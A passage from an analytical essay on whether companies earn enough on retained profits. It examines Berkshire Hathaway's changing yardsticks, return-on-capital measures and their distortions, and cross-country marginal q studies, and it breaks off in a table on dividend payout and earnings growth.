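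A year earlier, Buffett had told shareholders that he and Munger "will not change yardsticks" whatever the results. He kept the comparison with the S&P 500, but after the failure he emphasized a different period. Buffett wrote in *Warren Buffett’s 2013 Shareholder Letter* that Berkshire had beaten the index over the stock market cycle from the end of 2007 to the end of 2013, and that he expected it to do so over future full cycles. By his table, book value grew by about 73% over those six years while the index returned 44%, a clear success that depended on including 2008, a terrible year for stocks.

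Berkshire did not respond by paying a dividend. Its board had authorized it to buy back shares at up to 120% of book value, but the price never fell that low in 2013, so it bought none. It spent almost $18 billion that year on the utility NV Energy and a large stake in the food company Heinz.

Until 2009, according to The Rational Walk, the principle came with a promise that Berkshire would pay out its earnings if it could no longer create extra value by retaining them. The rewritten test sets two conditions for success but doesn't require Berkshire to do anything if it fails to meet them.

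By the test that Buffett had abandoned, Berkshire would have passed. Its share price rose by about $81,300 between the end of 2008 and the end of 2013. Book value rose by about $64,400 a share, which includes gains on stocks as well as retained profit, so each retained dollar created at least $1.26. The two tests give opposite answers in both of the recent periods:

| Period | Share price | Book value | S&P 500 | Old test | New test |
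|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 0% | +91% | +17% | Fail | Fail (price below book) |
| 2004–08 | +15% | +40% | −10% | Fail | Pass |
| 2009–13 | +84% | +91% | +128% | Pass | Fail (book behind index) |

### Did Buffett move the goal line?

Shareholders had good reason to be suspicious of a manager who changed his test just after failing it. In the same annual report, Buffett himself praised an "unbending standard" because it removes the temptation to see where the arrow lands and then paint the bull's-eye around it.

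Buffett argues that the old test had measured investors' mood, and the figures for 2004–08 support his argument. The Rational Walk pointed out that a strict reading of the test would have forced Berkshire to pay a dividend in February or March 2009, when stocks were near their lowest and cash was most useful. At the peak of the crisis the previous autumn, Berkshire had put $15.5 billion into companies that badly needed money.

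Buffett had been comparing Berkshire with the S&P 500 for decades when he rewrote the test. The old calculation left out what owners could have earned elsewhere, and many would have put their dividends in an index fund. In 2009–13 those owners would have done better with the fund than with Berkshire's shares, even though Berkshire passed the old test. Berkshire failed the new condition soon after he added it, which suggests that he didn't choose it to make the test easier.

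Still, the first condition now depended on investors' mood about 500 other companies instead of their mood about Berkshire. Berkshire passed in 2004–08 partly because the index ended that period at a very low price, and failed in 2009–13 partly because the index started from that price.

Buffett could have kept the old calculation and applied it over a longer period. Over 1971–80 and over 2004–13, Berkshire's share price rose by about $1.10 for each dollar added to book value, so both of its five-year failures become narrow passes over ten years. But a manager could then waste money for most of a decade before the owners had a result.

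The charge that Berkshire revised the test to suit itself is therefore weak when applied to the first condition. It is stronger when applied to the second, which a company can meet while wasting its newest money, and to dropping the promise to pay out. Berkshire's retention policy stayed the same whichever test it failed. The Rational Walk concluded in 2010 that no rule could replace management's judgment, and that few shareholders would have wanted a dividend in March 2009, because they trusted Buffett's record. They may well have been right to trust him, but a test that shareholders set aside when they trust management is of little use to owners whose managers have no such record.

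### From book value to a forecast

Buffett began to move away from book value in his letter for 2014. In its early decades Berkshire had mostly owned stocks, which its accounts valued at market prices, so book value stayed fairly close to intrinsic value. By 2014 it mostly owned whole businesses, whose value in the accounts is never raised, even when they become worth more. So he added the share price to the table of yearly results. Over fifty years the price had risen by 1,826,163% and book value by 751,113%, and Berkshire's managers thought the rise in price roughly matched the growth in intrinsic value.

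The share price thus came back as a measure for the very long run, five years after Buffett had found it too erratic for a five-year test. The two positions are consistent, since he had already written in the 2009 report that the change in the share price is the best measure of all over an extended period.

The test in Greg Abel's first letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, in February 2026, doesn't specify a time window, an index or a premium to book value. His "reasonably likely" standard is a forecast, like the rule Buffett argued for in his letter for 1984. It doesn't judge new decisions by old results, and a stock market crash can't by itself make Berkshire fail. But owners can't check it with arithmetic as Sargent did. Unless the board explains the reasoning behind its yearly review, shareholders will see only whether Berkshire pays a dividend.

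The forecast covers a large sum. *Berkshire Hathaway buys back $9.6 billion of its own stock* (Funk, 2026) reports that Berkshire held $377.4 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, up from $365.5 billion in June. That was close to the $381.7 billion that *Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway cash pile soars to $382 billion* (Rajbhandari, 2025) reported as a record a year earlier. MarketWatch's *The biggest takeaway from Berkshire Hathaway's latest quarter* (2026) gives a lower September 2026 figure, about $357 billion, and reports a 2% fall over the quarter.

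Abel wrote that some of this supports the insurance business and protects Berkshire against extreme events, and he described the rest as "dry powder" for future investments. A dollar Berkshire holds in Treasury bills is worth about a dollar to owners, because they could buy the same bills themselves, and slightly less after Berkshire pays tax on the interest. It meets Abel's standard only if Berkshire is likely to exchange it for something better.

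Berkshire has found a few such uses. In 2025 it agreed to buy Bell Laboratories, which makes rodent-control products, and the chemicals company OxyChem. Abel wished that Bell had been ten times bigger. Even OxyChem, for which KION reported a price of $9.7 billion, cost less than 3% of Berkshire's cash.

Berkshire bought none of its own shares in the five quarters to September 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it bought about $14.4 billion, including $9.6 billion from July to September, according to EconoTimes' *Berkshire Hathaway Repurchased $9.6 Billion in Shares as Earnings Fell* (2026). Berkshire is famous for retaining all its earnings, but in that quarter it paid out the equivalent of about three-quarters of its $12.7 billion in operating earnings through buybacks.

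Abel buys back shares only when he thinks they are worth more than they cost. Funk thought the buybacks had probably stopped by early November, after the Class A shares passed $878,000. If the price stays above Abel's estimate of intrinsic value, Berkshire will have to find more businesses to buy, let the cash grow, or pay its first dividend since 1967.

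## Measuring with earnings: the return on reinvested capital

An owner can keep investors' moods from affecting the test by using profit instead of share prices. If a company has retained $400 million, the owner can divide the resulting increase in yearly profit by $400 million to estimate r in the r/i formula, then compare r with the required return. But these figures come from the company's accounts, which can mislead in several ways.

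### Two measures for one company

The simpler measure is the return on retained earnings, which is the rise in yearly profit over some period divided by the profit retained during it. Suppose a toolmaker with no debt earns $100 million a year. Over the next five years it earns $600 million in total, pays out $200 million and retains $400 million. By the end it earns $140 million a year. The rise of $40 million is 10% of the money retained. If the owners require a 9% return, each retained dollar seems to be worth 10/9, or about $1.11.

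But the toolmaker also borrowed $200 million during those years, and some of the extra profit came from that money. The return on reinvested capital allows for this by dividing the rise in after-tax operating profit by the rise in invested capital. After-tax operating profit is what the company would have earned if it had no debt. Invested capital is the money tied up in running the business, including inventory, buildings, equipment and the price of any companies it has bought.

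The toolmaker's loan costs it $8 million a year after tax, so its after-tax operating profit has risen from $100 million to $148 million. Its invested capital has risen from $1,000 million to $1,600 million, so its return on reinvested capital is $48 million divided by $600 million, or 8%. The hurdle for this measure is the weighted average cost of capital, a blend of the returns that owners and lenders require. If that is also about 9%, each new dollar invested is worth only 89 cents.

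The toolmaker passed the first time only because it had borrowed at 4% and earned 8%, leaving the difference to its owners. Debt makes the owners' profit riskier, because the company has to pay its lenders first, so the owners should require more than 9%. To earn 9% on the whole $600 million, the toolmaker would have needed extra profit of $54 million before interest, or $46 million after it. That is 11.5% of the $400 million retained, and the toolmaker earned only 10%.

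Using operating profit and total capital corrects for the effect of debt, but it takes more work. An analyst has to estimate the tax the company would have paid without debt and count long leases as borrowing.

The analyst also has to decide whether to count spare cash as invested capital. In *Return on Invested Capital*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2022) of Morgan Stanley leave it out because they prefer to judge the business and its cash separately. They calculate that Microsoft earned 49% on its invested capital in the year to June 2022, but only 29% if its full $105 billion of cash and short-term investments is included.

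The one-dollar test should count uninvested cash, because the company retained it. Suppose a company retains $500 million, invests $100 million at 15% and leaves $400 million in the bank at 2%. Its return on reinvested capital is 15%, but its return on retained earnings is only 4.6%.

Both measures differ from the ordinary return on capital, which divides all of a company's profit by all of its capital and so mostly reflects decisions that managers made long ago. The toolmaker's ordinary return fell from 10% to 9.25%, still above the 9% hurdle, even though the new money earned only 8%.

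### A warning about comparing the return with the hurdle

Mauboussin and Callahan advise against comparing the return on reinvested capital with the required return. They say this measure makes good returns look better than they are and poor returns look worse. Their earlier paper, *Market-Expected Return on Investment* (2021), illustrates this with a company whose profit grows by 8% a year for ten years. Every dollar it invests adds 25 cents to yearly profit, and the required return is 7%. They calculate that its overall return is 16.2%, not 25%, and drops to 13.7% if the company keeps investing this way for twenty years. A company that earns 5% on its new investments over ten years has an overall return of 5.4%.

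Their calculation covers the whole investment program, including money the company won't spend for years. They assume this money earns 7% until it is spent, which pulls the overall return toward 7%, whether it would otherwise be higher or lower.

The warning matters when measuring the rate of return on the whole program, but it has little effect on the one-dollar test. The two rates always fall on the same side of the required return, so a company that passes on one also passes on the other. The r/i formula also gives the right value in the example. The company invests $312 million in today's money, and the extra profit is worth $1,114 million. That is $3.57 per dollar invested, the same as 25% divided by 7%. Both calculations assume that the extra profit lasts forever.

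### The core business that hides bad investment

In his letter for 1984, Buffett told shareholders not to judge retention simply by dividing a company's total extra earnings by its total extra capital. A superb core business can make that figure look good while the company wastes most of the earnings it retains.

Suppose a company retains $500 million over five years. It puts $50 million into its core business, which adds $60 million to yearly profit, and $450 million into new ventures, which add $18 million. Yearly profit rises by $78 million in total, a 15.6% return on the money retained. If owners require a 10% return, the company seems to have turned each retained dollar into $1.56.

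Yet nine-tenths of the money earned 4%. At a required return of 10%, the $18 million a year from the ventures is worth $180 million, so the company destroyed $270 million of the $450 million it put into them. The $50 million put into the core became worth $600 million. If the company had paid out the $450 million, its owners would have had $1,050 million in cash and value instead of $780 million. Owners would not have seen the problem in the share price either, because the company's market value would have risen by well over the $500 million it retained.

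A 120% return on new capital is possible because some businesses can increase their profit with very little new money, especially when prices are rising. Buffett's letter includes the record of See's Candies, Berkshire's chocolate maker, whose after-tax profit rose from $2.1 million in 1972 to $13.4 million in 1984, although it sold only 46% more candy and had only 47 more shops. It had roughly tripled its price per pound. A business like this produces far more cash than it can use, so its managers are always looking for somewhere to put the rest.

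Buffett compared the result to a golf event that pairs amateurs with a professional and counts only the best score on each hole. The team does respectably even if every amateur is hopeless. He thought many companies with consistently good returns had put much of their retained earnings into poor or even disastrous investments, usually overpriced takeovers of mediocre businesses. He said the managers would report the lessons they had learned from the latest disappointment and then make more such mistakes.

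He gave no figures for how common this was and named no culprits in that passage, but the arithmetic holds wherever a company has one very profitable business. He recommended that companies retain only what the core business could use and return the rest through dividends or buybacks. He wanted managers held to account for the poor investments no matter how profitable the company was overall.

The measure can also understate the return on new investment, because it attributes any change in the old business's profit to the new money. Suppose yearly profit from a company's dying business falls by $30 million, while $300 million of new investment adds $45 million. The new money earns 15%, but the company's total profit rises by only $15 million, an apparent return of 5%. Berkshire was in this position when its textile, department store and trading stamp businesses were shrinking.

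### What segment reports show

Public companies have to publish separate figures for their main lines of business, or segments. For the company with the superb core, full segment figures would look like this:

| $ million | Yearly profit, before | Yearly profit, after | Capital, before | Capital, after | Return on new capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 200 | 260 | 400 | 450 | 120% |
| Ventures | 30 | 48 | 300 | 750 | 4% |
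| Whole company | 230 | 308 | 700 | 1,200 | 15.6% |

The company as a whole still earns 26% on all its capital, so only the second row shows that anything is wrong.

Real segment reports are seldom this complete. Mauboussin and Callahan say the reports usually give sales and some measure of profit, but only some companies add assets or spending on equipment. An analyst has to estimate the capital in each segment, perhaps by assuming that invested capital is the same share of assets in every segment (about 63% at Microsoft). The analyst then has to compare the results with those of similar independent companies, because the share may differ widely between segments. The estimates have to add up to the published total, so if the analyst gives one segment too little capital, another gets too much.

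The rules require companies to report the same segments that their managers use to run the business, which still leaves a good deal of choice. If the company in the table reported by region, and each region had half of the core and half of the ventures, both regions would show a return of 15.6%. The company could also charge $15 million a year of the ventures' costs to the core. This would raise the ventures' return to 7.3% and lower the core's to 90%, which is still too high to draw complaints. If the company redrew its segments every few years, outsiders would have no five-year record to examine.

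A company may do any of these things for innocent reasons. Microsoft bought the professional network LinkedIn for $26 billion in 2016 and reported it in the same segment as its Office software. It published LinkedIn's revenue separately, but gave operating profit only for the whole segment. An owner could not tell from those figures what the $26 billion was earning, because the segment's profit included that of Office, the kind of core business Buffett had in mind.

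### Lags and business cycles

Profit usually arrives some time after the spending. Suppose a chemicals company begins building a $100 million plant every year, and each plant starts to earn $15 million a year three years later. After five years the company has spent $500 million, but only the first two plants are earning. Its return appears to be 6%, although every plant will earn 15%.

The usual correction is to compare the rise in profit with spending from an earlier period. Mauboussin and Callahan use a one-year lag and suggest measuring over three or five years, because single years are erratic. For the chemicals company, a one-year lag raises the measured return only to 7.5%, and it takes a three-year lag to get 15%. If the company keeps building one plant a year, the problem eventually disappears, because older plants open as it pays for new ones, but it comes back whenever spending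 speeds up or slows down.

This correction delays the assessment, because a five-year measurement with a three-year lag measures the return on money the company spent between three and eight years ago. Outsiders also seldom know the right lag, so a manager with poor results can always say it is too early to tell. A list of Mauboussin's principles published by the accounting firm KPMG suggests a partial answer, which is to invest to learn and then quit quickly if the prospects get worse. That requires managers to say in advance what would count as getting worse.

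The economy can distort the measure even more than a lag can. Suppose a car-parts maker earns $60 million in a recession and $140 million in the next boom. Between the two, it retains $400 million and spends it on factories that add nothing to earnings. Measured from recession to boom, its return is 20%. If it retains another $400 million before earnings fall back to $60 million in the next recession, its return from boom to recession is minus 20%. High fixed costs make these swings larger, because costs hardly change when sales do.

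An analyst can reduce the effect by comparing similar points in two cycles, or by averaging several years of profit at each end of the period. Both methods need a longer record, and nobody can be certain of a peak until it has passed. Averaging also makes a recent change in the quality of investment harder to see.

### Inflation

Suppose prices rise by 5% a year for five years. A company that earns $100 million and keeps selling the same quantity at the same margin will earn about $128 million by the end. It may have had to retain $140 million, all of it restricted earnings, just to replace inventory and equipment at higher prices. The $28 million increase is a 20% return on retained earnings, even though the company sells no more than before.

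To correct for this, an analyst can restate the earlier figures in current prices. The opening profit then becomes $128 million, and both the rise in profit and the return are zero. A return measured after inflation should be compared with a required return that is also after inflation. Choosing a price index is difficult because a general index may not match the prices of what the company buys and sells. Even a small error in restating the opening profit can be large compared with the rise in profit.

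Profit may also be too high if depreciation is less than the real cost of upkeep, as it was for the delivery firm with ten vans. Mauboussin and Callahan cite research showing that the size of this gap helps predict which companies will later write off assets. Buffett's "owner earnings" correct for the gap, but they require a guess about the cost of upkeep.

### Acquisitions

When a company buys another, its invested capital rises by the purchase price at once, but the hoped-for savings and extra sales may take years to arrive, so even a good acquisition usually looks poor at first. Microsoft's three-year return on reinvested capital was much lower after it bought LinkedIn, and in 2022 Mauboussin and Callahan expected another drop once it completed its $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard.

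Some analysts exclude from capital the goodwill (the part of an acquisition's price that accountants cannot assign to any particular asset) and other intangible assets that came with acquisitions. Excluding them raises Microsoft's ordinary return on capital for 2022 from 49% to 94%. The higher figure may describe how well the businesses run, but it is wrong for the one-dollar test because the full purchase price came out of the owners' money.

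Writing off a bad acquisition can also inflate the measured return. If a company admits that it paid too much, it writes off part of the price, which reduces its recorded capital. Suppose it retains $500 million, adds $30 million to yearly profit and writes off $200 million of an old purchase. Its recorded capital rises by only $300 million, so its return seems to be 10% instead of 6%. By 2022, Microsoft had written off $11.3 billion for the advertising company aQuantive and Nokia's phone business. Adding that back would lower its ordinary return for the year by about 3.5 percentage points. The correction is simple, but the analyst has to search old accounts for the write-offs.

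If a company pays for an acquisition with new shares, the analyst has to add the value of those shares to the money invested. Otherwise the return on retained earnings includes profit that the company bought with shares.

Mauboussin and Callahan would judge an acquisition by estimating the present value of the cash it will bring in and comparing that with the price, not by its return on capital. This deals with the timing problem, but it relies on a forecast instead of a result, and the best-informed forecasters are often the managers who wanted the deal.

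### Development costs

Accountants treat most spending on research, software, advertising and training as an expense in the year it occurs, even when the benefits will last for years. A company that spends heavily on these things invests a great deal of its owners' money before it reports any profit to retain, and that money never appears in its invested capital. This can make the return on reinvested capital meaningless. Mauboussin and Callahan give the example of Microsoft, whose after-tax operating profit, on reported figures, rose from $5.8 billion in fiscal 2004 to $13.0 billion in fiscal 2007 while its invested capital shrank by $1.1 billion, a return of about minus 650%. The usual correction is to treat part of the spending as an investment and write it off over several years. On that basis, Microsoft invested $6.6 billion and its profit rose by $4.7 billion, a return of 71%. The correction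 requires two more guesses, about how much of the spending was really investment and how long its benefits last. Following an economist's earlier study of Microsoft, Mauboussin and Callahan counted all research and development, 70% of sales and marketing and 20% of administration as investment. A manager who wanted to explain away a loss could easily argue for higher percentages.

### How widely returns vary and how long high ones last

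The best recent figures on how returns vary and fade cover the ordinary return on all capital. In *Competitive Advantage Period*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) examined American public companies outside finance from 1970 to 2024, treating part of their development and marketing costs as investment. A company's annual return exceeded its cost of capital in about half of all cases. A quarter of the results were at least 6.2 percentage points above the cost of capital, and another quarter were at least 4.7 points below it.

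A few companies account for most of the gains and losses in dollars. In *ROIC and the Investment Process*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2023) calculated companies' average annual earnings above their cost of capital from 2018 to 2022. The top tenth's earnings exceeded that cost by $890 billion, and the bottom tenth's fell $270 billion short. The combined earnings of the other eight-tenths exceeded it by $103 billion.

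High returns often last a few years, but they are far from certain to. In the same paper, 48% of the companies in the top fifth by return were still there three years later, while 15% had dropped to the bottom fifth. Over the same period, 12% of the companies in the bottom fifth rose to the top fifth.

Over longer periods, returns drift toward the average for their industry. The 2026 paper estimates that a company loses about 21% of its remaining advantage each year. A company that starts 20 percentage points above the average will typically be about 6 points above it after five years. In consumer staples, such as food and household goods, about 12 points would remain, but in utilities only about 3. High returns became less durable between the 1970s and the 1990s, though their durability has since recovered somewhat. Mauboussin and Callahan attribute part of the recovery to regulation that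 protects established companies and to big companies' spending on their own software.

A slow decline in the ordinary return can mean a very poor return on new money. Suppose a company earns 30% on $1,000 million of capital in an industry that averages 10%. Over five years it doubles its capital, and its return falls at the typical rate to about 16%. Its profit rises from $300 million to about $320 million, so the second $1,000 million adds only about $20 million a year, a 2% return. Most owners would still consider the ordinary return of 16% healthy. The 2% may partly reflect competition reducing the old business's profit, which might have fallen further without the new investment. Mauboussin and Callahan (2024) note that high returns combined with rapid growth in investment tend to precede sharp declines, so companies that reinvest heavily may do worse than the typical rate suggests.

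Share prices show how long investors expect a company to keep finding investments that earn more than its cost of capital. Mauboussin and Callahan estimate that this period is 5 to 20 years for most growing or mature companies. For Microsoft, at about $370 a share on March 31, 2026, they estimated 17 to 18 years, assuming that its profit would grow by 11% a year and that it would still earn about 17% on new capital at the end of that period. That would be remarkable, because they report that information technology companies' advantage over the industry average fades by 20% a year. At that rate, only about 2% of the advantage is left after 17 years.

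## What studies of many companies found

One company's record, even Berkshire's, can't show whether companies usually earn an adequate return on retained profit. In 1970 four economists, William Baumol, Peggy Heim, Burton Malkiel and Richard Quandt, published a discouraging estimate of this return for large corporations. They used a regression, which fits a line through the figures of many companies, to relate changes in profit to the amounts each company had invested earlier. The slope of the line is the extra yearly profit that typically went with one more dollar of investment.

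*Rates of return on corporate investment*, a 1993 paper by Mueller and Elizabeth Reardon, summarizes the results. Reinvested cash flow earned between 3.0% and 4.6% a year, significantly less than money raised from new debt or shares. Over the same period, shareholders could have earned 13% to 18% in the stock market. They may have required less than that, but even at a required return of 9%, a retained dollar would have been worth only 33 to 51 cents.

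Other economists soon challenged the estimate, and later papers supported both sides. Mueller and Reardon called the debate inconclusive and raised two objections of their own to the method: accounting profit is a poor measure of economic profit, and the researcher has to choose, more or less arbitrarily, the periods to compare and the lag between them.

The method may also have been biased against retained cash. A company that has just had an unusually good year has a lot of cash to retain, and its profit is likely to fall back afterwards whatever it does with the money. By contrast, companies often sell new shares because they have good projects waiting.

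A low measured return can also be misleading if an investment leads to better ones later. Merton Miller had ridiculed one version of this idea, writing that if IBM built a factory for its obsolete 650 computers and earned 2% on it, this would not let the company make more of its 7090s, on which it earned 40%. Gordon and Gould (1978), in *The Cost of Equity Capital*, replied that IBM would hardly have had the same opportunities if it had invested nothing for the previous fifty years. They accepted that an analyst who uses the full required return as the hurdle has to count the later gains too. A regression on a few years of profit leaves out most of those gains.

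### Measuring investment by what it adds to market value

Mueller and Reardon started from the fact that a company can always return its money to shareholders in full through dividends or share buybacks. A company that serves its shareholders will therefore invest only if the investment's present value at least equals its cost. This is the one-dollar test applied to all the money a company invests, not just retained profit.

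They measured the present value with share prices. If a company is worth M₀ at the start of a year and M₁ at the end, then

M₁ = M₀ + PV − δM₀ + μ

PV is the present value of the year's investment, δ is the rate at which the company's existing assets lose value, and μ is the market's error in valuing the company. Dividing PV by the amount invested, I, gives marginal q. If the error is zero,

marginal q = (M₁ − M₀ + δM₀) / I

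Suppose a company worth $1,000 million invests $150 million in a year and is worth $1,020 million at the end of it. Its market value has risen by $20 million, but its old assets would have lost $100 million at 10% depreciation. The investment has therefore added $120 million, and marginal q is 120/150, or 0.80.

The method needs no assumption about lags, because the share price should reflect all the profit investors expect from the investment, however late it arrives. It doesn't need an estimate of the required return either, because investors who think a project is risky will demand more profit from it before they value the company a dollar higher.

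Mueller and Reardon defined investment broadly. They started with retained cash flow, which is after-tax profit plus depreciation minus dividends, and added money raised from new debt and new shares, as well as spending on advertising and research. Because this measure includes depreciation, replacing worn-out equipment counts as a good investment only if the replacement is worth what it cost.

The depreciation rate is the weakest part of the calculation. In the example, a rate of 5% would lower marginal q to 0.47, and a rate of 13% would raise it to 1.00. Mueller and Reardon assumed 10% for every company. They thought this was about right for buildings, equipment and research, too low for advertising, and too high for the advantages of an established brand such as Coca-Cola, which seem to last indefinitely. If most of a company's value comes from an old brand, the 10% assumption makes its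 new investment look better than it is.

Mueller and Reardon applied the method to 699 large American corporations from 1970 to 1988. Critics at the time partly blamed the country's slow growth on managers who invested in obsolete technology and unprofitable mergers, and Mueller and Reardon concluded that the returns they found were consistent with that view. *Corporate Governance and the Returns on Investment* (Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu, 2003) cites their results among the evidence that returns on corporate investment are often well below the cost of capital.

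### Why average q misleads

Many studies of company performance use average q, also called Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by its whole stock of capital. Like Berkshire's premium to book value, average q can stay high while the newest investments are worth less than they cost.

A high average q may even make waste more likely. Gugler and colleagues point out that a company with little competition can have both a high average q and plenty of spare cash for its managers to spend on their own goals. Its high share price helps protect those managers from a takeover, they note in *Marginal q, Tobin's q, Cash Flow and Investment*.

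Average q can also be unfair to managers. A state-controlled company may have a low average q only because the state owns companies in unprofitable industries. Marginal q avoids this problem, because a company with few good opportunities can invest little and pay out the rest. Gugler and colleagues therefore argue that a marginal q below one always means managers have invested too much. This is slightly overstated, because a sensible investment can also fail through bad luck, though luck should even out over enough companies and years.

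### Results from 61 countries

The 2003 paper covers about 19,000 companies in 61 countries from 1985 to 2000, excluding banks and other financial companies. Gugler and colleagues regressed each company's yearly growth in market value on its investment, both as a share of its opening market value. The slope is marginal q. The regression also gives a depreciation rate for each industry, so they did not need to assume one. To remove general swings in share prices, they measured each company against the average for its country in that year.

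They grouped the countries by the origin of their legal systems because earlier research had found that these systems protect shareholders to different degrees. English-style law makes it easiest for shareholders to monitor and replace managers, and French-style law makes it hardest. The table shows marginal q for all investment and for each source of money. The first column uses a somewhat larger set of observations and is not an average of the other three.

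| Origin of legal system | All investment | Retained cash flow | New debt | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.02 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Scandinavian | 0.78 | 1.31 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| French | 0.59 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 0.52 |

On all investment, American companies had a marginal q of 1.05, British companies 0.85, and French and German companies 0.57 each. Chinese companies had a marginal q of 0.45, but the sample included only 70 of them. Results also varied widely among countries whose laws share an origin. Taiwan's law is of German origin, but its companies had a marginal q of 1.26, compared with Germany's 0.57.

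Even the 1.02 for English-law countries is weaker than it looks, because it is an average over all of a company's new investment. A company that stops investing when its good projects run out should average well above one, so many companies probably kept investing after that.

The second column comes closest to the one-dollar test. A dollar of retained cash flow added 86 cents of market value in English-law countries, 70 cents in German-law countries, 64 cents in French-law countries and 39 cents in the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe. Retained cash flow includes depreciation, so these figures cover money companies needed to replace assets as well as profit they could have paid out. The Scandinavian exception is based on only 350 companies.

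New debt came close to earning its cost everywhere. Gugler and colleagues attribute this to how companies get the money. Lenders can penalize a company that breaks its loan contract, while shareholders have no contract entitling them to a dividend. Managers also have to persuade a lender before they can borrow, but they already have the retained cash.

The German figure for retained cash may be too high. Companies in countries such as Germany are widely thought to understate their profits, partly to save tax and partly to discourage demands for higher wages and dividends. If investors allow for this, the companies have invested more than their accounts show, and each dollar has created less value.

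The 86 cents for English-law countries is uncertain for a different reason. It seems to conflict with other figures in the same paper. Gugler and colleagues also divided countries by how much information their accounting standards require companies to publish. In German-law countries, retained cash flow had a marginal q of 1.09 where standards were strong and 0.59 where they were weak. In English-law countries the figures were 1.32 and 0.83. This suggests that owners get better results when they can see what managers are doing. But by the paper's own scores, India is the only English-law country with weak standards, and the strong group includes the United States, which supplies nearly two-thirds of all the English-law observations. It is hard to see how the whole sample can give 0.86 when nearly all of it gives 1.32. This leaves it unclear whether retained cash passed the test in English-law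 countries, though it doesn't affect the ranking of the legal systems.

### Who owns the company

Buffett's remedy for managers who waste retained profit was to make them owners, and American data partly support him. Gugler and colleagues estimate that marginal q rises from 0.95 in companies whose managers and directors own no shares to 1.21 where they own 22%. It then falls to 0.92 at 68% and rises again after that. In *Fortune* 500 companies the turning points come at lower levels of ownership, about 12% and 40%.

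Their explanation is that owning shares gives managers a reason to care about the share price but also makes them harder to remove. In the middle range, managers are safe in their jobs while other people still bear much of the cost of their mistakes. Buffett and Munger owned 47% of Berkshire in 1984, which is within the range where more ownership usually goes with worse investment. Berkshire's good results therefore probably owed more to the two men than to the size of their stake.

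Outside the United States, control often exceeds ownership. Suppose a family owns half of company A, which owns half of B, which owns half of C. The family can control C with a claim on only an eighth of its profits. In Europe, estimated marginal q was 0.80 for companies whose main shareholder had equal shares of the votes and the profits, and which were neither low in such a pyramid nor tied to others by cross-shareholdings. It was 0.34 for companies that met none of these conditions.

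The type of owner mattered less than the legal system. In English-law countries, marginal q was above one whether the largest shareholder was a family, a financial institution, another company or the state, and where no shareholder held 10% or more. Family-controlled companies did best, at 1.08. In Austria, Germany and Switzerland, state-controlled companies had a marginal q of 0.37.

### How far to trust the share prices

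All these estimates assume that investors value investment correctly on average. Measuring over a long period reduces the effect of an error in the final market value. If the company in the earlier example invested $150 million a year for 19 years, a $200 million error would change its marginal q by only 0.07, compared with 1.33 if q were measured over a single year.

Investors may also anticipate a company's investments. The share price will then already be low if they expect the company to waste money, or high if they expect it to invest well, and will change little when the company makes the investment. In their paper comparing the two kinds of q, Gugler and colleagues accept that this pushes their estimates toward 1.0. A figure such as 0.59 would then understate the waste.

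Persistent mistakes by investors would be more serious. *The implications of retained and distributed earnings for future profitability* (Papanastasopoulos, Thomakos and Wang) reports that investors treat the components of retained earnings as if they all had similar implications for future profit. *Earnings, retained earnings, and book-to-market in the cross section of expected returns* (Ball, Gerakos and colleagues, 2017) found that the ratio of a company's accumulated retained earnings to its market value helps predict its shares' later return. Investors may have undervalued what some companies had built with retained money, or those companies' shares may have been riskier and had to offer a higher return.

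In the 61-country paper, Gugler and colleagues reply that they see no reason why investors in French-law countries should keep undervaluing investment, and that investors should correct such a mistake once they see the actual profits. This argument is persuasive against a steady bias over many years, but less so against a temporary one during a boom or crisis. Japanese companies outside the big business groups had a marginal q of 1.07 from 1985 to 1995 and 0.59 from 1996 to 2000. Their managers are very unlikely to have become that much worse so quickly. Part of the fall may come from the many companies that joined the sample in the later years, and much of the rest probably reflects the Asian financial crisis.

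The American figures may be off in the other direction, because the data end in 2000, around the peak of the technology boom. Companies that investors favored in the late 1990s could sell shares at high prices and invest the proceeds while their market value was still rising, so the 1.37 for new shares is especially suspect. Comparing each company with the national average doesn't remove this effect, because the boom lifted some companies much more than others.

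Surprises in profit may also make retained cash look more valuable than it is. An unexpectedly good year raises a company's share price and its retained cash flow at the same time, even if the company has not yet done anything useful with the cash. The true value of retained cash may therefore be even lower than these low figures.

### Waste in some companies, a shortage of money in others

The averages combine two very different groups. In English-law countries, 55% of companies had a marginal q of at least one on all their investment, and these companies had a marginal q of 1.48 on retained cash flow. The other 45% had a marginal q of 0.36 on retained cash flow. Some of this gap is automatic, because Gugler and colleagues sorted the companies by their marginal q on all investment. Even so, a researcher who studies mostly mature companies with few good projects could easily find that retained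 money earns very little, while one who studies young companies finds the opposite. Such differences between samples may be one reason the debate after 1970 made no progress.

A company with a marginal q well above one is probably investing too little. It may have good projects that outsiders can't judge, so it can't raise money for them on reasonable terms and has to rely on its own profit. Gugler and colleagues studied 560 American companies from 1977 to 1996 and found evidence that some were short of money for good investments and that managers at others overspent. Contrary to their expectations, they found no sign that the hostile takeovers of the late 1980s made managers more careful with spare cash.

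In the 1930s, a surtax on retained profits gave American companies a strong reason to pay them out. Companies that still retained a lot presumably wanted the money badly, either for good projects or for their managers' comfort. Calomiris and Hubbard found that many of the companies paying high rates of the surtax were in growth industries. They concluded that these companies' investment depended on their own cash mainly because outside money was hard to get, and less because entrenched managers wasted money.

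Mueller, Yurtoglu and Gugler, in *Corporate Governance and the Determinants of Investment*, found that European companies with good prospects invested too little and those with poor prospects invested too much. Both problems seem to be worse in Continental Europe than in English-speaking countries. A rule that made every company pay out more would help the owners of companies with poor prospects but hurt the owners of those with good prospects.

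### Payout and growth in the whole American market

In the late 1990s, American companies paid out a smaller share of their earnings as dividends than ever before, and some Wall Street strategists took this as a sign of rapid growth to come. The argument has some logic. Suppose shares sell for 15 times earnings and companies permanently cut their payout from 50% to 25%. The dividend yield falls by about 1.7 percentage points, so earnings have to grow 1.7 points faster each year for investors to earn the same return.

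Arnott and Asness (2003), in *Surprise! Higher Dividends = Higher Earnings Growth*, compared the payout ratio of the S&P 500 with the inflation-adjusted growth in its earnings per share over the next ten years. They sorted all the ten-year periods that began between 1946 and 1991 into four groups by the payout ratio at the start of each period.

| Payout at the start | Average yearly growth | Worst | Best |
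|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.4% | −3.4% | 3.2% |
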